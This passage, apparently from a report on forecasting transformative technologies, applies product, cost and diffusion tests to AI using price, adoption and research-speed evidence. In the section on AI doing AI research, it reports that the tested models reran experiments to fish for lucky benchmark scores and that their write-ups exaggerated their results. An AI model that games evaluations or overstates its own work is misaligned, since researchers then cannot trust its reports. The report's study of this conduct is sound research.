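|---|---|---|---|---|
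| Not superseded | Still the best tool for its purpose | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Economic impact | Changed how humanity does business | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Centralisation | One person or group developed it within ten years | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Immediacy | Full impact within ten years | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniqueness | Little or nothing like it before | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactual impact | Nobody else could have invented it | 1 | 4 | 3 |
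| **Score that Torres gives** | | **60** | **90** | **63** |

Communism therefore scores higher than the wheel, mainly because Karl Marx developed it almost alone while several peoples invented the wheel independently. That difference is relevant to who deserves the credit, but not to how much the wheel changed society. The Web's marks add up to 21 out of 30, which is 70 per cent rather than 90. Torres also says that the Web took less than ten years to have its impact, which should earn 5 marks for immediacy instead of 1. Correcting that would raise the score to 83 per cent.

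The main defect is that every criterion has equal weight. An invention with almost no economic impact could get 1 mark on that criterion and 5 on all the others, and its score of 87 would be well above the wheel's.

Forecasting with the Transform-o-meter also requires information that nobody has yet. The marks for economic impact and immediacy depend on what the technology eventually does, so the user has to predict those effects before scoring them. Torres accepts the criticism that speed is a poor measure of how transformative something is, but keeps speed in the score because a fast-moving AI system would need urgent attention. Torres describes the method as a first attempt, and its list of questions could be useful even without the total score.

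### A base-rate example

A base rate is how often something happens in general, before considering the details of a particular case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inventors produce 1,000 novel products and 10 of them eventually transform society. Of those 10, 8 pass the product test early on. The other 2 fail because, like the printing press and the shipping container, they do an old job more cheaply. Of the 990 ordinary products, 200 also pass, because many products are new and useful without changing society.

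| Evidence so far | Transformative products | Ordinary products | Probability of transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Passes the product test | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Its cost is also falling steadily | 6 | 30 | 17% |
| Some users have also reorganised and gained from it | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Passing the product test makes transformation about four times as likely, but the probability is still only 4 per cent. Once the cost is falling too, it rises to 17 per cent. The general rule is:

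> New odds = old odds × (share of transformative products with the evidence ÷ share of ordinary products with it)

Among products that pass the product test, the odds of transformation are 8 to 200, or 1 to 25. Costs then fall for 75 per cent of the transformative products and 15 per cent of the ordinary ones. Because falling costs are five times as common among transformative products, the odds for a product whose costs fall rise fivefold, to 1 to 5.

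Falling costs are weaker evidence that a technology is transformative if they are also common among ordinary products. If costs fell for 60 of the 200 ordinary products instead of 30, the probability that the technology is transformative would be 9 per cent rather than 17.

The example also shows how much a biased history can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster takes the base rate from books that describe all 10 transformative products but only 90 of the ordinary ones. With the same pass rates, the forecaster would think that a product that passed the product test had a 31 per cent chance of transforming society, instead of 4 per cent. If the product's costs were also falling, the estimate would be 69 per cent instead of 17 per cent.

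To get a better base rate, a forecaster can use a list made before the results were known, such as Gartner's hype cycles from the 1990s. Such lists still favour technologies that attracted attention, but they include the disappointments. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Green and Armstrong for choosing historical comparisons. At least five experts name as many similar cases as they can and rate how similar each one is. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case. This makes it harder to choose a comparison such as electricity just because it succeeded.

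### Signs to track and dates for review

A forecaster should decide what to watch, and when to check it again, before the evidence comes in. The suggested intervals below are longer for signs that take longer to appear.

| Sign | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the service, against the best alternative | Falls steadily without subsidy | Falls only while someone covers the losses | Every year |
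| Performance in ordinary use | New versions quickly fix the worst faults | The same faults remain after several versions | Every year |
| Continued use | People still use it a year later, and for more of their work | Most people try it and stop | Every year |
| Job advertisements | Research jobs appear in many industries | Jobs stay with the firms that make it | Every two years |
| Reorganisation | Users who change how they work gain from it | Even well-placed users gain nothing | After five years |
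| Patent citations | Many fields build on it | Few fields do (weak evidence) | After ten years |

An average can be a misleading measure of reorganisation. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health computing specialists were more likely to cut their costs, though only after several years. Hospitals without such specialists nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. An analyst who looked only at the average hospital could have missed the gains, so it is better to follow the best-placed users separately.

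Forecasters can also write down in advance how each result would change their forecasts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 5 per cent probability that fuel cells will power at least a quarter of the new heavy lorries sold worldwide in 2045, and plans to review it in December 2031. The forecaster will raise the probability to 20 per cent if moving a tonne of goods by fuel-cell lorry then costs no more than by the best alternative, and lower it to 2 per cent if it costs more.

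Today's forecast should equal the average of the two later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result. If the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-six chance of the good result, that average is (1/6 × 20) + (5/6 × 2), or 5 per cent, which matches today's figure. If the average were 10 per cent, the forecaster would have a reason to raise the forecast without waiting for 2031.

If fuel cells power only a tenth of new heavy lorries in 2045, the predicted event did not happen, even if their share is growing quickly. The forecaster may make a new prediction for 2055 but should score the old one first.

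## Applying the product and cost tests to AI

"AI" covers too many products for a single product test. People use it to draw pictures, write code and prove theorems, and each job has a different next best alternative. Most of these are old jobs that AI does more cheaply, so they fall mainly under the cost test. Better evidence of novelty comes from cases where AI has produced something nobody had before.

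AI image generators do a job that people already did. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a study of whether American adults can recognise AI-generated images. They identified images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. An advertiser who needs a photograph of a kitchen can now get a close substitute. The advertiser mostly just saves the photographer's fee, because the generated picture does nothing a photograph could not.

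### New results and their alternatives

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For decades mathematicians had wondered whether the equations can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed. In *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Conover (2026) reports that OpenAI set thousands of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps with little supervision) to work on the question. According to Live Science's September 2026 article "Why would you ruin your career?", about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can break down, and a computer checked it.

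The result was new, because nobody had proved it before. The next best alternative is harder to identify because credit for the proof is unclear, as Washenko (2026) explains in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had unpublished work on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which goes further because it needs no outside force on the fluid. Terence Tao described it that month in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...".

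The next best alternative to OpenAI's system was a rival team that was perhaps a few months behind, but that team also relied heavily on AI. To judge whether AI in general is transformative, the right comparison is with mathematicians working without it. They had failed for decades and might have needed many more years, so AI does very well on this comparison.

The proof's practical value is much less certain. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, finds that the proof seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a controversial loophole. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, writes that engineers may wait years for a use, if one ever comes. Like the hot-air balloon in 1783, the proof did something no one had managed before, but for now it mainly interests specialists.

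Protein design is closer to practical use, but AI has more competition there. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. The next best alternative was specialised software such as RFdiffusion. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares the two. Of 322 small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets in the laboratory, while the original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 per cent.

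These percentages come from separate experiments, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test. In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of antibodies, the proteins that recognise germs. About two-thirds of the redesigned antibody fragments, 179 of 272, could still attach to their targets. On MotifBench, a computer-scored benchmark, 43.7 per cent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion, but nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in the laboratory.

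GPT-6 and RFdiffusion both design proteins that are new to the world. GPT-6 may be more convenient, since a biologist can describe the protein in ordinary language and use the same model for the rest of a project. That would be a modest gain under the product test. The gain would be larger if laboratory tests confirm the internal model's higher scores.

Decoding historical ciphers falls somewhere between an old job and a new one. In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers", that the engineer Carter Church had decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours using GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

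These messages may have been solvable without AI, even though no one had read them before. Codebreakers have solved other old ciphers by hand or with ordinary software. Few people have the skill and time to do this, and some of the letters may never have had a serious attempt. Those would probably have taken an expert weeks or months, so AI lowered the cost of a job people could already do. Solving a cipher that had defeated many specialists would be better evidence of a new ability. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst could find out how much effort people had already put into each item on the list.

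### Coyle's question: what will AI do for people?

New results can be impressive but worth little to anyone. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that researchers studying AI and growth almost always ask how far AI could raise productivity, and rarely ask what the higher productivity would be for. Coyle cites a set of scenarios that Anthropic built by analysing how AI would affect jobs, in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year. The fastest growth comes with 12 per cent unemployment. Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting human needs, so its pace will depend on how much people value the solutions AI provides.

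Coyle also thinks a successful technology eventually stops driving growth. Printing now makes up about 0.5 per cent of British output and electricity generation about 2 per cent, although the economy could not work as it does without them. If AI makes much intellectual work cheap and abundant, Coyle expects its share of the economy to fall too. Coyle guesses that more value will then come from human relationships and trust.

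A technology can bring a very large benefit even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Suppose the price of light falls by 90 per cent and people use five times as much of it. They spend half as much on light as before but are much better off. A low share today is also a poor guide to how much a technology added to growth while that share was falling. American factories had their great surge in productivity while they were still installing electric motors.

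Coyle's question is a useful addition to the product test because an AI company can demonstrate an ability long before anyone has a use for it. The three results above benefit mathematicians, drug researchers and historians. Far more people are waiting for what drug researchers might produce than for what the other two groups might, even though the protein designs were the least novel of the three results.

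Coyle sees a price that keeps falling dramatically as the sign that a technology will be transformational. Most technologies that reorganised a whole economy fit this rule, but it is too strict, since nuclear weapons were transformational and never became cheap. Analysts can already check whether AI fits it.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 per cent every three months, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarising the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, and 54 times as fast as the fall for electricity in the century up to 1973.

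For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall in price at 725-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The fall was steeper partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

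*The Price of Progress* (Thompson and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat lower rate in an earlier estimate, with the price of reaching a given benchmark score falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying part of the cost. This matters because a subsidised price does not pass the cost test. But a steady subsidy would make AI look cheaper in every year without changing how fast its price fell. Even if the subsidy had grown, so that OpenAI charged the full cost of running o3 in 2025 but only a tenth of the cost of running Luna in 2026, the true cost would still have fallen more than 70-fold.

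*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall, using the prices that companies post for a million tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. An index that follows each model's own price fell by only about 7 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Like the price indexes that missed the improvement from candles to lamps, this index records no change when a company releases a better model at the same price as the old one.

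Zhu therefore used scores on many benchmarks to estimate how much buyers pay for models of different ability, and then worked out how the price for a given level of ability changed. This price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. Average posted prices rose slightly, so all of the fall came from better models. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the price for a given level of ability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

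A 13-fold fall is a drop of 92 per cent a year. Zhu's and Epoch AI's figures seem far apart because they measure different things. Epoch AI follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score. Zhu's index covers all models on sale, many of which are not the cheapest for their ability, and it measures the price per token instead of per answer. Epoch AI's figure is better for finding out what is now possible at low cost, while a statistical office adjusting the prices of all AI services would need something closer to Zhu's.

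Both methods depend on benchmark scores, which can rise because a model saw similar questions in training. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones and found signs consistent with this in six. Leaving those six out hardly changed which models ranked highest, but it lowered most estimates of the fall in price. Zhu also withdrew an estimate of a faster fall from the paper's first version, after finding that a change in the data source had produced part of it.

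### Why the best models still cost more

A buyer who always wants the best available model may see no fall in price. Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Newer models often reach their best results by writing long chains of reasoning, and agents may run for hours. The company that provides the model pays for this computing every time somebody uses it, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

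The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this cost will persist and slow AI's progress. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost can be large at first but falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. If a task costs $1,000 when a model first manages it, and the price falls 13-fold a year, it will cost $77 after one year and $6 after two. On that trend, a job that AI could at first do only at an uneconomic price would soon become cheap for it to do. The trend comes from exam questions and puzzles, though, and may not hold for agents that work for days.

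Total spending on AI can rise while each answer gets cheaper, because people ask for more answers and give AI harder work. According to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. That growth is not evidence against AI on the cost test, just as a rising national lighting bill would not have been evidence against the light bulb.

### The cost of a correct result

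Benchmark prices omit the cost of finding and correcting AI's mistakes. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested measuring the cost of a completed task that someone has checked, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices. Zhu tried to estimate the price of completed tasks but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, mainly because the data on how many tokens each model used came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

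An example shows why the two prices can behave so differently. Suppose an expert who costs $60 an hour needs 30 minutes to answer a science question and always gets it right. AI gets 75 per cent of such questions right. The expert takes six minutes to check each AI answer, spots every mistake, and then answers from scratch the questions AI got wrong.

> Cost per correct result = AI attempt + human check + (share of failures × cost of the expert's own answer)

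| Method | AI attempt | Check | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | – | – | – | $30.00 |
| AI at the January 2025 price | $0.30 | $6.00 | $7.50 | $13.80 |
| AI at the mid-2026 price | $0.0004 | $6.00 | $7.50 | $13.50 |

AI saves more than half the cost, but nearly all of that saving was already available in January 2025. The 725-fold fall in the price of an AI answer lowered the total cost by only 2 per cent, because the expert's time makes up almost all the rest.

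The formula also gives a rule for when AI is worth using at all:

> AI attempt + human check < share of successes × cost of the expert's own answer

Here the right-hand side is 0.75 × $30, or $22.50. If checking an answer took 25 minutes, using AI would lose money even if the AI were free.

Missed mistakes can matter more than either. Suppose the expert catches only four-fifths of AI's errors, and each missed error later costs $500 to fix. Out of every 100 answers, five would be wrong without the expert noticing. The average cost would rise to $37, which is more than the expert costs working alone, though the gap would be smaller if the expert also made mistakes.

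The price of AI matters much more for long jobs. Suppose a task takes the same expert eight hours, at a cost of $480. An agent costs $200 per attempt, succeeds half the time and produces work that takes the expert an hour to check. Adding $60 for checking and an average of $240 for the expert to redo failed attempts brings the total to $500, slightly more than the expert alone would cost. If the agent's price fell tenfold, the total would be $320. Further price falls will therefore make little difference to quick questions but could make a great difference to work that agents do over many hours.

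These figures are invented, except for the two AI prices and the 75 per cent score. Exam questions overstate AI's ability because real work rarely comes with a list of possible answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two with the highest general ability scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer in that position still has to pay for checking the AI's work.

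The cost of checking may help to explain why AI's most impressive results have come in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so thousands of agents can fail and a mathematician only has to look at the one that succeeds. Decoded letters are also easy to check, because a wrong solution usually produces nonsense. But somebody has to make and test each protein design. At GPT-6.2's success rate, a laboratory must test about nine designs for each one that works, compared with about five at the rate in the RFdiffusion paper. If the laboratory work costs much more than the computing, a cheaper language model could not make up for that difference.

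### AI as a process for AI research

AI could also lower the cost of research, which is why Baily and colleagues compared it to a microscope. AI companies are a natural place to look for this effect because their researchers use AI heavily. If AI speeds up their work, the next models should improve faster.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a long record of how well its models predict text before their final training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to share such figures as a basis for safety standards, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The first stage of building a language model, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token in a text. Researchers measure its errors with log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

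> Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses OpenAI's tests of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and at a rate of about 17 per cent a year after it.

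This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, although there are so few models that a few releases could change the slopes. It does not show that AI caused the improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. Human researchers may have solved an old problem and then applied all their delayed improvements at once. If so, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is now doing much of the research, the faster rate is more likely to last, so the figures for 2027 should help to distinguish the two explanations.

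Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. For example, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

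The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall faster, but two broad indexes of ability show no matching change. On 5 December METR researchers offered the hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. For now, the faster fall in loss is weak evidence that AI's usefulness has grown faster.

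Outsiders have trouble checking the companies' own accounts. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to confidential information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

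One such dispute concerns Anthropic's models, which began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that acceleration, and Anthropic may simply have made the same change later.

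A direct test is to give AI a research problem and compare its solution with a human one. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, did this for Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Owen compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It was published too late to be in either model's training data, and neither model had internet access.

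GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, put Sol's result at 35 per cent on a generous reading, but note that its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have adapted techniques it already knew. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models' final write-ups exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. Researchers had to check everything, which would add a lot to the cost of a correct result.

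Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still could not match it. Neither could Fable 5 when Owen gave it the paper's text. So the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

The test is good evidence that these models could not reliably do this kind of research alone in 2026. But it covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding standard, since many human projects also fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and computing power, and count how many succeeded.

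Inventing a training method is also only one way to improve a model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The results may not hold for large models, but they suggest that an AI good only at collecting and filtering text could speed up progress a great deal and still fail Owen's test.

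AI can speed up research considerably before it can do any part of it alone. Suppose programming and running experiments take 60 per cent of a researcher's time, and AI makes that part five times as fast. A project that took 100 days would then take 52, with 12 days for programming and experiments and 40 for everything else. Even if AI did the programming and experiments instantly, the project would still take 40 days unless AI could also help decide what to try and whether the results were real.

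## Applying the diffusion test to AI

As of late 2026, a large share of workers in rich countries use AI, but many use it for only a small part of their work. Few employers report that AI has changed their output or staffing.

### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Baily and colleagues put the share of American firms at about 17 per cent in March 2026.

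Part of the gap may come from what counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues count tools that make images or process data with machine learning, as well as those that generate text. The weight a survey gives to large firms also affects the result, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 900 small firms, of which 10 per cent use AI, and 100 large ones, of which 80 per cent do. Then 17 per cent of all firms use AI, but if the large firms employ 70 per cent of the workforce, 59 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it.

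Asking workers directly avoids this problem. The European Central Bank did this in June 2026 and published its analysis on 27 November. According to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026), 44 per cent of employed respondents used AI at least once a week, and about 18 per cent used it daily.

### How much they use it

More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. Most of them were chief executives or senior finance managers, though, and a programmer might use AI all day.

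Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, give a more detailed picture of American workers. In four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation and showed them its ten most important tasks, according to an official database. Workers then marked the tasks they regularly did and the ones for which they used generative AI. This gives an adoption rate for each task:

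> Task adoption rate = workers who use AI for the task ÷ workers who do the task

Bick and colleagues call the adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow". Workers use it in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers do. Use is highest in management and professional jobs, especially in business, finance and computing, and lowest in personal services. The adoption rate does not measure how much of each task AI does.

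These results suggest that AI's abilities are not the only limit on its use. If they were, people doing the same task would mostly make the same choice. Economists have published several "exposure scores", which predict which jobs AI is most likely to affect. Depending on the score, these explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with a lot of freedom in their jobs use it more.

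AI companies' records of conversations are a poor guide to who uses AI. More than 15 per cent of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT are classified as editing written material, yet only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to improve a contract is drafting a legal document, but the software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it may count the request as editing.

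Running agents is a heavier use of AI than asking a chatbot single questions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with yearly revenues above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

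### What has changed so far

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, more than 90 per cent said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years, and 89 per cent said it had not affected sales per employee.

These answers do not rule out a small gain. Suppose everyone at a firm used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and got 25 per cent more done in that time. The firm's output per hour would rise by about 0.9 per cent, which an executive could hardly detect among normal changes in sales.

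The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and reducing employment by 0.7 per cent. So they expected about half of the productivity gain to come from employing fewer people. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.25 per cent. All of them answered by January 2026, so they could not take account of that year's new models.

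Workers are more positive than executives. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of the AI users in the European Central Bank's survey said they completed more work, and 47 per cent said the quality improved. This does not necessarily contradict the executives' answers, which were given several months earlier and covered whole firms, including employees who did not use AI. Workers may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

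National statistics show little effect from AI so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review written for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. They did most of the analysis in June 2026. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The researchers still think AI is likely to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

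Building AI has had clearer effects on the economy than using it. Investment in data centres has climbed sharply, and so have the prices of goods they need, such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that together these effects were large enough to raise overall inflation. But a construction boom is weak evidence of diffusion, since a rush to build railways would also raise the price of iron before any trains ran.

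There are a few signs of reorganisation. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. If this became routine, it would change what software companies sell, but the survey shows only that these organisations have done it at least once.

### The argument that diffusion takes decades

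The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They consider electricity and the internet normal too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They think AI has to pass through several stages before it affects society, and that something limits the speed of each one. Narayanan gives an example and a measure for each stage in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

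| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

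Mistakes in a product can stay hidden until people use it. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

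Learning from real use is also slow. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, notes that AlphaZero needed only three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop, with painstaking trials on real roads. Most businesses are somewhere in between. They can test AI more safely than a carmaker can, but much of what their staff know is not written down, so AI cannot read it.

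In the slides, Narayanan also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so AI could do each task well and still not replace the person.

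Narayanan and Kapoor cite an older study, in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The newer surveys show more use, but the pattern of many users and few hours still holds for the executives.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. Institutions would still limit how fast even self-improving AI could spread, they argue, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Economic statistics could test their argument, however. If AI clearly caused a large, economy-wide rise in productivity within the next five years, that would be strong evidence against it.

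### Why AI might spread faster

Factories had to buy electric motors, while an office can try a chatbot on computers it already owns. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that this makes AI more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which took off in years. It also objects that surveys of adults miss AI that companies build into their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a product without changing how they work. Cheap access probably explains why AI gained users quickly, but much of the benefit of electric motors came from rearranging the factory, and offices may have to make similar changes.

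A more important difference is that AI might do some of the rearranging itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that future systems could adapt to each organisation, solve problems with their own installation and learn on the job. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records.

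McKinsey's figures offer a rough check on this. Smaller organisations tend to have fewer technical staff, so they should gain most from AI that needs little help to install. Yet large organisations expanded their use of agents in the past year, while use in smaller ones did not grow. This suggests that AI had not yet removed the main obstacles by mid-2026, though later systems may. Some obstacles are not technical. For example, an agent can prepare an application to a medical regulator, but the regulator still has to approve it.

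AI could also spread through new firms that overtake slow ones, and Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use it more. If the ratio of sales by firms built around AI to sales by their rivals rose by 50 per cent a year, the AI firms' share of the market would go from 10 to 90 per cent in about 11 years, compared with 31 years for electric motors in American factories. But this could happen only where customers can switch. Nobody can start a rival court system or air traffic control service, so AI could transform advertising long before it transformed the law.

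In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discuss a further limit, which is that AI has to be used in real situations to learn from its failures. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan has accepted that this argument would be much weaker if skills that AI learned in games and simulations carried over to open-ended tasks. Researchers can test whether they do, which should help settle the dispute sooner than arguing about whether AI resembles electricity.

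The disagreement about speed is smaller than the titles suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Its main objection is that a slow start is evidence about institutions, not about how far AI will eventually change human life. An analyst should therefore state the date to which any verdict on AI's diffusion applies, because someone can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case for 2035 and reject it for 2075.

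### The cost of checking

In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will raise productivity even as much as the computer did. He notes that American output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, then slowed. One measure of productivity, which allows for how hard firms were working their staff and machines, grew by only 0.2 per cent in the year to the end of 2025.

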